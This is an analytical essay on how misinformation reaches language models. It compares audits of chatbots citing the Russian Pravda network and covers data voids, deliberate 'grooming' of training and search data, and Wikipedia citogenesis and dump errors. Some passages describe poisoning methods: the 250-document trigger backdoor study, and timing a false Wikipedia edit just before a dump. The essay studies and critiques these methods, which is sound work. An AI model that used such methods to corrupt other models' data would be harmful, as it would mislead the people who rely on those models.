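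NewsGuard tested each story with an innocent question, a leading question that assumed the story was true, and a prompt from a user who wanted to produce misinformation. Some of the misinformation prompts included instructions for getting around a chatbot's safeguards. In the Harvard audit, Alyukov and colleagues used neutral questions and asked for a yes or no, an explanation and a list of sources. For example, when NewsGuard asked "Why did Zelensky ban Truth Social?", six of the ten chatbots repeated the false story that he had banned Trump's social media platform. Alyukov and colleagues asked whether he had banned it, and none of the 32 answers linked to a Pravda site.

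The prompts alone could account for the gap. If NewsGuard's 150 innocent prompts had produced false answers at the Harvard rate of 5%, the other 300 would have needed a rate of about 48% to give the overall result. That is plausible for questions that presuppose a falsehood or ask for one. NewsGuard's report doesn't break down the results by prompt style, so readers cannot check this.

The studies also scored answers differently. NewsGuard counted an answer as misinformation if it repeated a false claim with only a caveat urging caution, while Alyukov and colleagues counted an answer only if it confirmed the claim. They also accuse NewsGuard of confusing answers that repeated a claim with answers that flagged it as disinformation. NewsGuard's published rules classify answers that flag a claim as disinformation as debunks, so the criticism seems fair only for answers with vaguer warnings.

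In the Harvard audit, thirty answers linked to Pravda sites without supporting the false claim. According to the appendix by Alyukov and colleagues, ten of these said that reports conflicted and ten called the claim unverified. Counting all twenty as misinformation would raise the audit's misinformation rate from 5% to about 10%. Other answers may have hedged without linking to Pravda, but the stricter scoring probably explains less of the gap than the prompts do.

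The percentages in the Harvard audit also rest on fewer independent observations than its total of 416 answers, because the instances of each chatbot received identical prompts and almost always behaved alike in whether they linked to Pravda. All 34 answers with such links came from five of the 52 combinations of chatbot and question. Copilot produced 28 of them, including all eight attempts on each of three questions. The overall rate of 8% is an average of 27% for Copilot, 6% for Grok and zero for ChatGPT and Gemini, so a different choice of chatbots would have changed it considerably. NewsGuard did not publish results for individual chatbots, so the two audits' results for the four chatbots they both tested cannot be compared.

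Timing may also have lowered the Harvard figures. Alyukov and colleagues ran their test on April 22, 2025, almost seven weeks after NewsGuard published corrections of the same five stories. By then, a chatbot that searched the web could have found NewsGuard's report. When Radina later asked ChatGPT and Copilot about two of the stories, both chatbots rejected the stories and linked to fact-checkers.

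### Data voids

A data void is a topic that few reliable pages cover, so searches return unreliable ones. Michael Golebiewski and danah boyd developed the idea for search engines, and Alyukov and colleagues apply it to chatbots that search the web. On their account, a chatbot cites Pravda when a user asks about a detail that no reputable outlet has covered and the search returns little else. This can happen without anyone manipulating the chatbot.

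Alyukov and colleagues' main evidence is which questions produced links to Pravda. Three of the 13 questions were about widely debunked claims, such as whether NATO forces fight in Ukraine, and none of the 96 answers to them linked to Pravda. All the links came from answers to narrower questions, such as whether the Pentagon supervises 13 biological weapons laboratories in Armenia. The researchers argue that successful "grooming", the deliberate flooding of the web to influence language models, would have produced links on all kinds of questions.

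This explains the links better than it explains the false answers. Of the 21 answers that supported a false claim, only four used a Pravda link to do so. Gemini gave 14 of the 21 and never linked to Pravda. The errors without Pravda links may have come from other web pages, from the models' weights or from invention.

Alyukov and colleagues think it unlikely that the chatbots made up their false answers, partly because several chatbots gave the same false answers to the same prompts. That argument would be stronger if the questions had been open-ended. A yes-or-no question about a false claim has only one wrong answer, so chatbots that err independently will still agree.

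The data-void account is also compatible with deliberate manipulation. Alyukov and colleagues reason that an operator trying to exploit data voids would concentrate on obscure topics, whereas Pravda copies pro-Kremlin material whether or not Western media cover it. But a network that republishes almost everything will fill many voids without targeting them, and an operator could plan on this or benefit from it without planning to.

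The pattern also cannot distinguish retrieval from training. In the formula for frequency matching, q = f / (f + t), a false claim gains most from repetition when *t*, the number of documents with the true answer, is small, as it is for obscure topics. Models that had learned Pravda's claims in pretraining should therefore also be weakest on those topics. They might repeat a claim from their weights without linking to any site, so the number of links is weak evidence of what they learned in training.

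NewsGuard does not seem to have answered the Harvard paper directly, but its staff had already accepted much of the data-void account. Its other co-CEO, Gordon Crovitz, blamed data voids in a commentary that preceded both audits, *‘Data Voids’ Cause AI Models to Spread Russian Disinformation*. McKenzie Sadeghi, who co-wrote the March audit, argued in Lawfare that some failures occur unintentionally because false stories spread widely, while others come from deliberate attempts to corrupt AI systems. In December 2025, Brill described Pravda's articles as filling an information void. The remaining dispute is over intent and how often ordinary users encounter the problem.

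### Later audits

In December 2025, NewsGuard tested the ten leading chatbots with 30 prompts about false claims from Russian influence operations, and they repeated the claims 20% of the time. The prompts differed from those in March, so the lower rate is not necessarily an improvement. NewsGuard also sells the data it promoted as a remedy. Its *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026) reported a higher rate of more than 28%, but for ten false claims in the news generally, so that rate cannot show whether Pravda's influence has grown.

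The highest rates come from an audit that looked only at data voids, in this case claims that appear on Kremlin-aligned sites but have little or no mainstream coverage. In *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026), the Global Disinformation Index asked Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large about such claims. Claude repeated the claim in 70% of its answers and Mistral in 71%.

The answers counted as "repeated" include those that attribute the claim to Russia's Ministry of Defense and warn that nobody has confirmed it. Claude presented the claim as true in 28% of the answers that repeated it, or about 20% of all its answers. Mistral did so in 48%, or about 34% of all its answers. These overall rates are well above the 5% in the Harvard audit, but the two results do not conflict, because GDI asked only about data voids.

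One question was whether Russia had taken control of the Ukrainian village of Volnoye. Over eight attempts, Mistral's answers ranged from finding no evidence to stating as fact that Russia had taken it. Asking each question only once can miss this variation. The Russian claim dated from July 2026 and the models cited news reports about it, so they almost certainly got it through retrieval.

GDI also tested software that removes 191 listed sites from Claude's search results. The software reduced the number of matched answers with listed sites in their search results from 30 of 34 to one. Ten answers agreed with the claim in one condition and 13 in the other, a difference too small to interpret. NewsGuard had pointed out that blocking Pravda might not help much because the same falsehoods remain available from the outlets that Pravda copies.

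The British think tank Demos tested five models on 50 claims from another Russian source, the Foundation to Battle Injustice, a fake human rights organization founded by Yevgeny Prigozhin. *AI chatbots citing Russian propaganda sourced from EU-sanctioned outlet* (Nilsson-Julien, 2026) reports that 16.6% of answers treated the foundation's material as legitimate or endorsed it, while 52% rejected or debunked the claims. Another 30.9% discussed the topic without mentioning that the source was under sanctions. OpenAI objected that the researchers used a model that was available only to developers and has since been retired. The results may differ from what ChatGPT users would have seen.

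In NDR's smaller test, chatbots cited Pravda in answer to two of 30 queries.

All these rates depend on questions that researchers chose. The American Sunlight Project estimated actual exposure at no fewer than 500,000 "Russian-influenced" answers about Ukraine per month in the European Union. It used survey data and Google search trends to estimate how many such questions people ask, then multiplied that number by about 18%, the share of Russian-influenced answers that another research group, the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, had found in its own queries. The project considers its total conservative because it assumed only one news-related visit per person per month. But ordinary users may ask less obscure or less loaded questions than researchers do, which would make 18% too high. Only the companies have the data on real conversations needed to settle this, and Alyukov and colleagues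 ask them to publish it in aggregated form.

### From search results to training data

Reports on the March audit often described it as evidence about training. NewsGuard began its report by accusing the network of infiltrating the "retrieved data" of chatbots, but Meduza changed this to training data in its headline, *Russian disinformation network flooded training data to manipulate Western AI chatbots* (2025). NewsGuard's report made this confusion more likely, since a later passage explains grooming as saturating training data with disinformation. Neither NewsGuard nor Alyukov and colleagues compared answers with search turned on and off, so their audits cannot show that Pravda's text had reached any model's weights.

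DFRLab studied an earlier stage, the supply of training text, by auditing Common Crawl. It found only 37 articles from the English-language Pravda site in the entire archive in November 2024, but about 40,000 a year later. The site's sitemap, a list of its page addresses, makes the pages easy for crawlers to collect. DFRLab suspects that Common Crawl's software also began ranking the domain higher. Even so, the number of pages on the site grew much faster than the number in the archive.

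Forty thousand pages are a tiny part of an archive that adds about two billion every month. As DFRLab recognizes, the total matters less than the amount of other text on the same subjects. Pravda might supply most of the English pages about a nonexistent laboratory in Armenia but almost none of those about Ukraine's president. Deduplication would probably remove many identical articles from Pravda's sites, but translations into different languages would remain.

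DFRLab ran its completion tests on the largest Llama 3.1 base model, whose training data ends almost a year before the archive held even 37 English-language Pravda articles. DFRLab acknowledges that most Pravda material is too recent for this model and that it could not assess how much of it models have memorized. The tests therefore used older material from other operations:

| Material | In Common Crawl | Result of the completion test |
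|---|---|---|
| RT article on alleged biological laboratories | Archived at least 17 times in 2023 | Nearly verbatim |
| Reliable Russian News, part of the Doppelgänger operation | Nearly 10,000 pages | Not reproduced |
| Articles on Glassbridge sites | No article text on the pages checked, since the crawler does not run JavaScript | Not reproduced |

The model also completed the CGTN press release.

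The RT result is good evidence that some state propaganda reached the model's weights, but it is weak evidence about Pravda, because RT has a large audience and other sites may have copied the article. The contrast with Reliable Russian News also shows why page counts can mislead. Seventeen captures of one article may give a model seventeen copies of the same text, whereas 10,000 pages may hold thousands of articles that each appear once or twice. Since a model's ability to recite a text rises steeply with the number of copies, the model could have trained on those thousands of articles without being able to recite them. DFRLab's conclusion that Doppelgänger has "made little progress in compromising LLMs" is therefore too confident.

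### DFRLab's stronger conclusions

Common Crawl contains propaganda, so DFRLab's claim that training data "has already been compromised" is true of the raw archive. It has not been established that Pravda text remains in the filtered corpora that developers train on, and DFRLab cautions that Meta filters and deduplicates its data.

It also predicts that the 40,000 pages will "almost certainly" skew future models on subjects that matter to Russian foreign policy. This is plausible for claims that few other pages address, but on well-covered subjects the Pravda pages would have to outweigh a much larger body of reporting. DFRLab supports its warning by citing the finding that 250 documents can compromise a model, and Centrum.cz goes further by presenting 250 documents as enough to get information into one. The main experiment behind that number trained models to produce gibberish after a trigger,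 and the training data had no competing text about what should follow the trigger.

The two research groups also disagree about which subjects are poorly covered. DFRLab considers the RT article dangerous partly because of a lack of non-Russian reporting on the alleged American laboratories in Ukraine. Alyukov and colleagues count the laboratories among the well-known claims that mainstream media have extensively covered and debunked. If they are right, the RT article is a weak example of text that could dominate what a model learns. DFRLab did not ask the model whether the laboratories exist, so the completion does not show whether the article influenced its answers.

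A better test would use a model whose training data runs to 2026 and whose weights are public, so that researchers can query it without a web connection. They could measure its answer preference on claims that Pravda promoted heavily and compare the result with that of an earlier version of the same model. To attribute a change to Pravda, they would have to train two models that differ only in whether their training data includes Pravda's pages.

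Pravda does no original reporting, but its translations contain distinctive errors, so a completion test could at least identify its wording. One English headline that Alyukov and colleagues cite begins "Tsrushnik's confession", which leaves a Russian slang word for a CIA officer untranslated. A model that reproduced the rest of that article, including its mistakes, would very probably have trained on Pravda's version or a copy of it, not just on the Russian original.

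## Wikipedia errors that acquire sources

Pravda articles trace back to pro-Kremlin outlets or Telegram channels, but a false statement on Wikipedia may cite a respectable newspaper, and a reader can tell only from the dates that the newspaper took the statement from Wikipedia. The cartoonist Randall Munroe named this process citogenesis in his webcomic *xkcd* in 2011. Somebody adds an unsourced claim to Wikipedia, a publication repeats it, and an editor then cites the publication as evidence. The result is circular reporting, in which several reports seem to confirm one another but all go back to a single source.

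### The man who did not invent the toaster

One well-documented case began in a lecture at the University of Surrey. According to the BBC's *Alan MacMasters*, the lecturer warned his students not to use Wikipedia as a source, and mentioned that a friend of his, "Maddy Kennedy", had named himself there as the inventor of the toaster. A student called Alex replaced Kennedy's name in the article with that of the friend sitting next to him, Alan MacMasters, and wrote that the toaster was invented in Edinburgh in 1893.

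The table combines chronologies from the BBC and the *Single-page Edition* (2022) of The Signpost, the newspaper that Wikipedia's volunteers write about the site.

| Date | On Wikipedia | Elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| 6 February 2012 | Alex credits MacMasters in the article on toasters | |
| 2012 | | The *Daily Mirror* lists his toaster among great British inventions |
| February 2013 | Alex creates a biography of MacMasters, with an altered photo of himself | |
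| 2013–2014 | | The BBC and *The Scotsman* repeat the claim |
| From 2016 | | Children's history books include it |
| 2018 | | The Bank of England lists MacMasters among 989 eligible candidates for the £50 note |
| July 2022 | Editors propose deleting the biography after a 15-year-old questions the photo | |
| September 2022 | The title redirects to a page about hoaxes | |

The first commercially successful electric toaster probably came from General Electric in the United States, where Frank Shailor applied for a patent in 1909.

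Alex told the BBC that the media would pick up his inventions, then he would cite those reports, and "they would become fact". The Signpost names the *Mirror*, the BBC and *The Scotsman* among the sources that came to support the biography. Neither account dates the edits that added these citations. In MetaFilter's *Alan MacMasters* (2022), a discussion of the BBC story, one commenter reported that an archived copy of the biography from 2014 had only a few references, none of which mentioned MacMasters. If this unverified report is right, the biography at first stayed up with citations that did not support it, and the circular ones were added later.

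The same commenter thought the BBC had exaggerated the hoax, since its story named few victims beyond a tabloid, a television chef and some schoolchildren. The Signpost's evidence suggests a wider reach. In August 2022, after the English Wikipedia had removed the biography, Google still named MacMasters as the inventor of the electric toaster and cited the Hagley Museum and Library's website. The BBC reported that more than a dozen books in various languages also credited him.

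All these publications amount to one source, which was a joke, but their wording differs too much for deduplication to reduce them to one document. For example, ACM Ubiquity's *Toaster extraordinary ordinary things* credits MacMasters in the middle of a history of toast that starts with the ancient Egyptians.

Some articles about the exposure disagree with the BBC on when the hoax began. *15-Year-Old Uncovers Major Wikipedia Toaster Hoax That Fooled The Media For Years* (Felton, 2022) quotes an interview in which the hoaxer dated the lecture to 6 February 2011. Input's *A long-running Wikipedia hoax and the problem of circular reporting* also gives 2011, but it drew on the same interview, published by the Wikipedia-criticism site Wikipediocracy, so the two articles are not independent evidence for that year. The BBC and The Signpost give 2012, which is more likely because 6 February 2011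 was a Sunday, an unlikely day for a lecture.

### Claims that came back after editors removed them

Nobody seems to have challenged MacMasters on Wikipedia for ten years. In other cases, editors removed a false claim, and then a publication that had copied it helped bring it back.

Wikipedia's *List of citogenesis incidents* starts with Sir Malcolm Thornhill, the supposed maker of the first cardboard box. Someone whose account was active for only one day added the claim to Wikipedia in 2007. Another editor removed it a year later, but other accounts kept restoring it. By 2009 it had reached at least two books, and it eventually appeared on hundreds of web pages. In 2016, someone cited one of those books as a source for the claim in the Wikipedia article. The list's entry on Thornhill is tagged "citation needed", so this history is less certain than the toaster's.

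The comedian Dave Gorman's Wikipedia article once falsely said that he had interrupted his career for a sponsored hitch-hike around the Pacific Rim. The claim disappeared from the article but later returned with a citation to *The Northern Echo*, which had written in September 2014 that he "once hitchhiked around the Pacific Rim countries". Gorman told the story on his television show in 2016.

These cases show that correcting a claim only on Wikipedia may not be enough. Once another publication has copied it, an editor who later finds that publication can restore the claim in good faith, with apparently better evidence than it had before.

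### Hoaxes, honest mistakes and newspaper errors

In an ordinary hoax, no outside source repeats the false claim for Wikipedia to cite. The Signpost's *Persistent hoax* (2006) describes how a man called Alan Mcilwraith apparently added himself to a list of honorary British knights in October 2005. An editor removed him two hours later, noting that a Google search found no mention of him. Mcilwraith then created a biography of himself with photographs in military uniform, but editors doubted that too and deleted it. The press covered him only months later, and reported on the hoax itself.

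The editor's Google search was a sensible test, and it worked because nobody had copied the claim. The same search for MacMasters would have returned newspapers and a museum that had repeated the error.

Jar'Edo Wens, an invented Aboriginal deity, had a Wikipedia article for almost ten years, and several books discussed him, according to Input. The hoax spread, but it meets the strict definition of citogenesis only if someone then cited one of those books on Wikipedia, which Input does not report.

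Citogenesis can also begin without a hoax. In March 2009, someone added the wrong release date for Casio's F-91W digital watch to Wikipedia, giving it as 1991 instead of June 1989. The BBC, *The Guardian* and Bloomberg repeated the error before watch enthusiasts got it corrected in June 2019. Nothing in Wikipedia's summary of the case suggests that the error was a joke.

A newspaper can also make an error, fail to correct it, and then serve as a source for Wikipedia. The citation isn't circular in that case, because the newspaper didn't get the error from Wikipedia. Editors can tell the two cases apart by checking whether the claim appeared in print before the Wikipedia edit. They did this for "Jewel Voice Broadcast", a supposed English name for the radio address in which Emperor Hirohito announced Japan's surrender. Google Books apparently has no uses of the phrase from before someone added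 it to Wikipedia in 2006, and its use has risen steeply since. When an editor proposed renaming the article in 2020, others voted the proposal down because so many recent sources used the phrase.

Circular sourcing occasionally makes a false claim true. In 2006, a prankster wrote on Wikipedia that the Pringles mascot's first name was Julius, and the company's marketing later adopted the name. A language model that learned the name from the prank would now be correct, even though the name was false when the prankster added it.

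The loop affects a model that follows the frequencies of its corpus because it leaves copies of the error behind. A deleted hoax may survive on a few pages that duplicate Wikipedia, but a citogenesis error also survives in articles by professional journalists, each in different words. The writer Ben Koo came across such an error when he looked into a basketball scandal at Boston College in 1978–79. Many pages named Joe Streater as a culprit, although Streater wasn't on the team that season. Koo eventually concluded that all of these pages went back to Wikipedia, which had named Streater for more than six years. The dates puzzled Koo, but a model has no equivalent reaction. If Li and colleagues' experiments with invented biographies carry over to real text, a model may even give more weight to the newspaper versions because of their style.

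### Wikipedia's weight in a training corpus

An error on Wikipedia may also affect a model more than the same error on an ordinary page, because developers have often given Wikipedia extra weight in training. The best-known figures, from 2020, are for GPT-3. According to DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X*, Wikipedia contributed about 3 billion of the 499 billion tokens in GPT-3's dataset, which is 0.6%. DFRLab also gives Wikipedia's share as 3%. Both figures can be correct if 3% is Wikipedia's share of the text sampled during training, as 60% was Common Crawl's.

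On that reading, the developers sampled a Wikipedia token about five times as often as the average token in the dataset, and nearly seven times as often as a token from Common Crawl, which supplied over 80% of the tokens.

Suppose that Wikipedia gives the false year for the bridge, 1931, and ten independent web pages give 1913. If every page has equal weight, a frequency-matching model assigns 1931 a probability of 1/11, or 0.09. If the Wikipedia article counts seven times, the probability is 7/17, or 0.41. If five newspapers then copy the error in their own words, the probability rises to 12/22, or 0.55, so one mistaken edit has made the false year more likely than the year given by ten independent sources.

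The sevenfold weight describes past models, and most makers of current ones don't publish such figures. The weight also varies with the corpus, and Wikipedia was only a tiny part of the Chinese text that Waight and colleagues searched.

Wikipedia can also influence a corpus because some filters keep web pages that resemble it. A page that copies or imitates an encyclopedia article should score well under such a filter even if the article is wrong. Checking the footnotes instead of the style might not help much. In a bachelor thesis summarized in Bayer's *At least 80 million inconsistent facts on Wikipedia*, Luca-Philipp Grumbach tried to predict from an article's external sources whether it had a reliability problem, but in first experiments the model could not do so reliably. Citogenesis would be especially hard to detect this way, because the sources it produces are often reputable.

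An error can also spread from one language edition of Wikipedia to others. MacMasters still appeared in about a dozen editions when The Signpost went to press in August 2022. Cappa and colleagues (2025) point out that volunteers write and update the editions independently, so a correction in English does not automatically reach the rest.

Translation can make one source look like several. From May 2010, the English Wikipedia article on the Playboy Bunny credited the costume to a tavern in Urbana, Illinois, without citing a source. The claim spread to a Malaysian newspaper, the *New Straits Times*, in 2011 and to *The Sun* in 2017. It also entered the French, Spanish, Catalan and Italian editions of Wikipedia. The Catalan article cited the *New Straits Times*, and the Italian article cited *The Sun*. Someone comparing these two articles would find the same claim backed by newspapers from different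 continents and might reasonably take this for corroboration.

Other reference works can be part of the loop too. In 2019, the physician James Heilman discovered that DrugBank, an online database, had copied a large amount of text from Wikipedia's articles about drugs, many of which cited DrugBank. A corpus that included both would contain two apparently authoritative references on the same drug, though the editors of each might not have checked the facts they took from the other.

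### Errors that a dump preserves

Wikipedia's articles change constantly, but developers need a fixed text for a training corpus. They can get one from a dump, a file that holds the articles as they stood when the Wikimedia Foundation copied them. If editors correct an error an hour later, anyone who reads the live page, including a chatbot with web access, will see the correction. But the error remains in the dump and in every corpus built from it.

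The longer an error lasts, the more likely it is to enter a dump. If dumps are T days apart and an error lasts d days, with d smaller than T, the chance that it appears in a dump is about d/T. In August 2022, someone on the British parliament's network deleted a section from the biography of the politician Kwasi Kwarteng, and another editor restored it after one minute. With a dump every 30 days, the chance that the shortened version would appear in one was about 1 in 43,000. Someone who knew the schedule could greatly increase the chance of a false edit being included by making it just before the copy.

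At the other extreme, the MacMasters biography lasted from February 2013 to the summer of 2022, so any English Wikipedia dump from those nine years should contain it.

Between these extremes, whether a dump includes an error is a matter of luck. In the summer of 2022, anonymous editors of the Spanish Wikipedia inserted a date of death for Conor McGregor, a mixed martial arts fighter who was alive. Others removed it, but it kept reappearing for several weeks. The Signpost counted 51 edits to the article between 15 June and 22 August. Two dumps from that period could differ on whether McGregor was dead. Google also declared him dead for a time, evidently because it took its information from the article while the false date was there.

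Using a newer Wikipedia dump helps only with the encyclopedia's own text. A 2023 dump would not contain the MacMasters biography in English, but a corpus that combined it with Common Crawl could still contain the newspaper articles and blog posts that repeated the biography. In the frequency formula, the correction removes one heavily weighted page from *f* but leaves the copies.

Some problems on Wikipedia last so long that almost any dump would include them. Shi and colleagues (2025) found 1,181 citations of retracted scientific papers. They classed 71.6% of these as problematic, because editors had added them before the retraction, or afterward without mentioning it. Such citations persisted for a median of 1,344 days, or nearly four years. Corrections took longer when the retracted paper had many academic citations.

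### Warnings that disappear

Wikipedia's editors often attach a maintenance tag to a doubtful statement instead of removing it at once. The tag is a standard notice, such as "citation needed" after a sentence or a banner above an article whose statements conflict. A human reader sees the tag with the text and can doubt both.

Hou and colleagues (2024) explain in *WikiContradict*, from which Bayer quotes, that developers typically strip maintenance tags when they turn Wikipedia into a pretraining dataset. A model therefore usually gets the doubtful text without the tag. The study itself tested how models deal with contradictory passages in a prompt. To find real examples, Hou and colleagues searched Wikipedia for three tags that mark inconsistencies, either within one article or between two. About 1,200 articles had such a tag, and from these they built 253 test questions.

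Within a week of the first doubts in July 2022, editors put a "hoax" label at the top of MacMasters's biography. A dump made while the label was there would contain both, but the usual cleaning would remove the label. The corpus would then contain a straightforward account of a Scottish inventor, with no sign that the editors had stopped believing it.

Ordinary web crawls may treat tags differently, because "citation needed" is visible text on the finished web page and an extractor may well keep it. The same sentence could therefore enter one corpus with its warning and another without it. Even when the warning is kept, it might not make a model less likely to treat the sentence as true.

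Tags also cover only the problems that editors have noticed. Semnani and colleagues (2025) looked for contradictions that nobody had tagged. They built a system called CLAIRE, in which a language model searches Wikipedia for statements that conflict with a given fact, and applied it to 700 facts drawn at random from the English edition. It flagged 44 facts, and human checkers confirmed a contradiction for 23 of them, or 3.3% of the sample. At that rate, the whole encyclopedia would contain about 80 million such facts.

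The headline's "at least" is a little too strong. The researchers call their estimate a lower bound because CLAIRE probably misses some contradictions, but it rests on only 23 cases, and the 99% confidence interval runs from 1.6% to 5.0%, or about 38 million to 122 million facts. Even the low end would mean that Wikipedia, which developers treat as one of their better sources, exposes models to many contradictions during training.

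Most of these inconsistencies seem to be small. In a separate collection of 331 inconsistent facts, which Semnani and colleagues deliberately weighted towards likely problems, 54.7% concerned numbers, and in 23.0% the numbers differed by one.

A search for contradictions would also miss a successful citogenesis error. The toaster article, the MacMasters biography and the newspapers all agreed with one another. CLAIRE compares Wikipedia with itself, so it can find a claim that editors have corrected in one article and left in another, but not a false claim that every article repeats.

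### Links to the Pravda network

In citogenesis, the outside publication has usually copied Wikipedia by accident, but a publisher with a political aim can also become a source for Wikipedia. In March 2025, DFRLab and the Finnish company CheckFirst reported finding 1,907 links to the Pravda network on 1,672 Wikipedia pages in 44 languages.

| Language edition | Links to Pravda sites |
|---|---|
| Russian | 922 |
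| Ukrainian | 580 |
| English | 133 |
| French | 28 |
| Bashkir | 28 |
| Chinese | 25 |
| Tatar | 25 |
| German | 19 |
| Polish | 17 |

The Russian and Ukrainian editions account for 79% of the links. English Wikipedia has 133, which is very few for an edition that had more than 6.5 million articles in 2022. Across all languages, most of the links led to one site, crimea-news.com, which DFRLab identifies as the network's first version. Editors may have known it only as a regional news site.

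These counts don't establish DFRLab's claim that somebody used the sources "strategically" to shape the historical record. DFRLab also reads overlaps between biographies in several languages as coordination, but editors often translate articles from one language edition to another, references included, which would produce the same overlaps. Many of the Ukrainian articles document Russian military losses, which would be odd for a Kremlin campaign. An editor looking for the date of an attack or the death of an officer might have found a Pravda page through a search engine and never considered who ran it. Without the history of who added each link, it is hard to tell a campaign from ordinary editing.

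The investigators counted links rather than false statements. Many of the articles were biographies and chronologies, and a Pravda page can be an accurate source for the date of a regional election. A link also does not add the linked page's text to a corpus. From the Wikipedia article, a model can learn only the sentence that the editor wrote, so the effect on training depends on how many of those sentences are false, which is unknown.

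DFRLab also questioned ChatGPT, Copilot, Perplexity and Gemini about Pravda sites. None of them warned users about the network, even when the links they gave led to reports that exposed it. These answers cited web sources, so they are evidence only about retrieval.

### Testing a model for a citogenesis error

No published study seems to have traced a particular citogenesis error into a model's weights. Such errors were in Wikipedia for years, and records of training data show that developers used Wikipedia. Some models were therefore very likely trained on the MacMasters biography, but this evidence doesn't establish what they learned from it.

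The toaster would be an awkward first test because several people and companies contributed to its invention, so there is no single agreed answer to compare with MacMasters. Felton's debunking also complicates the evidence because it quotes the biography's invented account of a fatal kitchen fire, in which MacMasters blamed the victim for lacking "appropriate respect for the power of the electric toaster". A model that could complete that sentence may have learned it from the debunking. To rule this out, researchers would need a model whose training data ends before July 2022.

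The Casio watch would be a better test because it has one true year, 1989, and one false one, 1991, and the date of the correction is known. Researchers could take models with published weights, some trained on data from before June 2019 and some on much later data, and measure how likely each is to answer 1991 rather than 1989 without a web connection. If the older models favored 1991 and the newer ones did so less strongly, that would suggest that the error had affected the weights and that the correction later had too.

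It still wouldn't show that the error came from Wikipedia, because the BBC, *The Guardian* and Bloomberg had published it too. Showing that would require training two otherwise identical models, one with the uncorrected Wikipedia article and one without it, and keeping the news reports in both.

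## Two errors that passed through models into scientific papers

Nobody seems to have traced a citogenesis error into a model's weights, but researchers have tested models for two errors that also appeared in scientific papers. The first is "vegetative electron microscopy", a meaningless phrase that probably began with a misread page or a mistranslation. The second is bixonimania, an eye condition that a Swedish team invented in 2024 to find out whether chatbots would describe it as real. There is good evidence that models reproduced both errors, but much less that the papers got them from a model. News reports nevertheless tend to say that a model picked up each error from the web and that researchers who relied on the model put it into their papers.

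### A phrase from two columns

Scanning electron microscopy images a surface by moving a beam of electrons across it. Biologists call a bacterium vegetative when it is growing rather than dormant as a spore. Both terms are common in microbiology, but there is no such technique as vegetative electron microscopy.

In November 2022, a Russian chemist who uses the pseudonym Paralabrax clathratus pointed out that a paper about removing ibuprofen from wastewater contained the phrase. Alexander Magazinov, a software engineer in Kazakhstan who looks for fraudulent research, then found it in several other papers, most of which had authors from Iran. According to Retraction Watch's *As a nonsense phrase of shady provenance makes the rounds*, Magazinov suggested that it came from a 1959 article printed in two columns. On one page, "vegetative" in the left column is next to "electron microscopy" in the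 right. Software that reads straight across both columns joins them into one phrase.

In *A weird phrase is plaguing scientific papers*, Snoswell, Witzenberger and El Masri (2025) of the Queensland University of Technology (QUT) trace the phrase to two 1950s papers in *Bacteriological Reviews*, whose digitized text runs the columns together. They also describe a second possible origin in Farsi, where the words for "scanning" and "vegetative" differ by a single dot. Two Iranian papers, from 2017 and 2019, contain the phrase in English captions and abstracts.

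The QUT researchers think two unrelated errors happened to produce the same phrase. The dot better explains the Iranian papers, because anyone who opens the 1959 article sees two ordinary columns, and the joined phrase exists only in the text that software extracts from the scan. A model could have learned the phrase from either source, since both Iranian papers appeared before OpenAI released GPT-3 in 2020.

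### Older and newer models

The QUT researchers gave models passages from the original papers to see whether they would continue them with the nonsense phrase or something more sensible. GPT-3 consistently produced the phrase, while two older models, OpenAI's GPT-2 and Google's BERT, did not. The error was still present in GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 3.5.

Witzenberger told Freethink (*AI thinks “vegetative electron microscopy” is real*) that this difference shows roughly when the error arrived. The team then compared the models' known training data and concluded that the error most likely came through Common Crawl. BERT was trained on books and Wikipedia, GPT-2 on pages that Reddit users linked to, and GPT-3 mostly on Common Crawl. Freethink points out that the team could make this comparison only because OpenAI had named the dataset in its GPT-3 paper.

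This is a reasonable inference by elimination, but Common Crawl was not the only difference between GPT-2 and GPT-3. GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters, over 100 times as many as GPT-2, and larger models generally memorize more of their training data, so GPT-2 might have trained on the phrase without being able to reproduce it. GPT-3's data also included two collections of books whose contents OpenAI did not list. BERT is a particularly weak comparison because its developers trained it to fill gaps in sentences, not to continue them.

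Searching for the phrase in the crawls that OpenAI used would be a more direct check. But the archive holds millions of gigabytes, and Snoswell and colleagues note that few researchers outside large technology companies have the computing resources to work at that scale. Even a successful search would not show whether GPT-3 learned the phrase from the scans or from the Iranian papers.

A model may complete "vegetative electron microscopy" in an old passage but rarely suggest the phrase to somebody writing a new paper. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that a corpus contains "scanning electron microscopy" a million times and "vegetative electron microscopy" 20 times. After the words "vegetative electron", a model that matches these frequencies will almost always write "microscopy", because nothing else follows those words in the corpus. But if the model chooses which kind of electron microscopy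 a study used, it will write "vegetative" only about once in 50,000 attempts.

The QUT test is closer to the first situation because the passages came from papers in which the word "vegetative" belongs, so it doesn't measure how often a model would put the phrase into a new manuscript. The published description also doesn't mention asking the models what the phrase means, so Freethink's headline overstates the evidence.

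Snoswell and colleagues call the phrase a "digital fossil" and suggest that it may now be permanent. That seems premature, because several news articles have described the phrase as nonsense since the models they tested were trained. A model trained on those articles could learn both to complete the phrase and to reject it.

### How the phrase reached later papers

Google Scholar listed 22 papers with the phrase in April 2025. The phrase became more common in the 2020s, as one would expect if authors were getting it from language models. Magazinov proposed that a model reproduced the phrase in machine-written text and a network of fraudsters then copied that text into other papers. The QUT team tested models and did not establish how the papers were written, although Freethink writes that the team has "seemingly proven his theory right".

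The phrase may have reached these papers in other ways. It cannot have come from GPT-3 in the papers from 2017 and 2019. The wastewater paper was public by the time the chemist commented on it in November 2022, and OpenAI didn't release ChatGPT until the last day of that month. The wastewater team could have used GPT-3 directly, but few researchers were writing papers with it yet.

The Farsi slip could also explain many of the later papers, even if no model had memorized the error. An author who types the wrong letter and pastes the sentence into translation software will get "vegetative", because that is the correct translation of the misspelled word. Copying is another possibility. Nicholas Wise, a researcher at Cambridge, matched the wastewater paper to a Farsi advertisement on Telegram that offered authorship of the paper. Such advertisements are typical of paper mills, businesses that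 sell fabricated research and often reuse text.

Comparing the sentences around the phrase might help to tell these explanations apart. Identical wording in several papers would suggest copying, and an isolated slip in an otherwise original Iranian paper would suggest a translation error.

| Step | Evidence | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Scans joined words from neighboring columns | Digitized text of two papers from the 1950s | Demonstrated |
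| A one-dot error put the phrase into papers in 2017 and 2019 | Similarity of the Farsi words | Plausible but untested |
| GPT-3 and some later models reproduce the phrase | Completion tests | Demonstrated |
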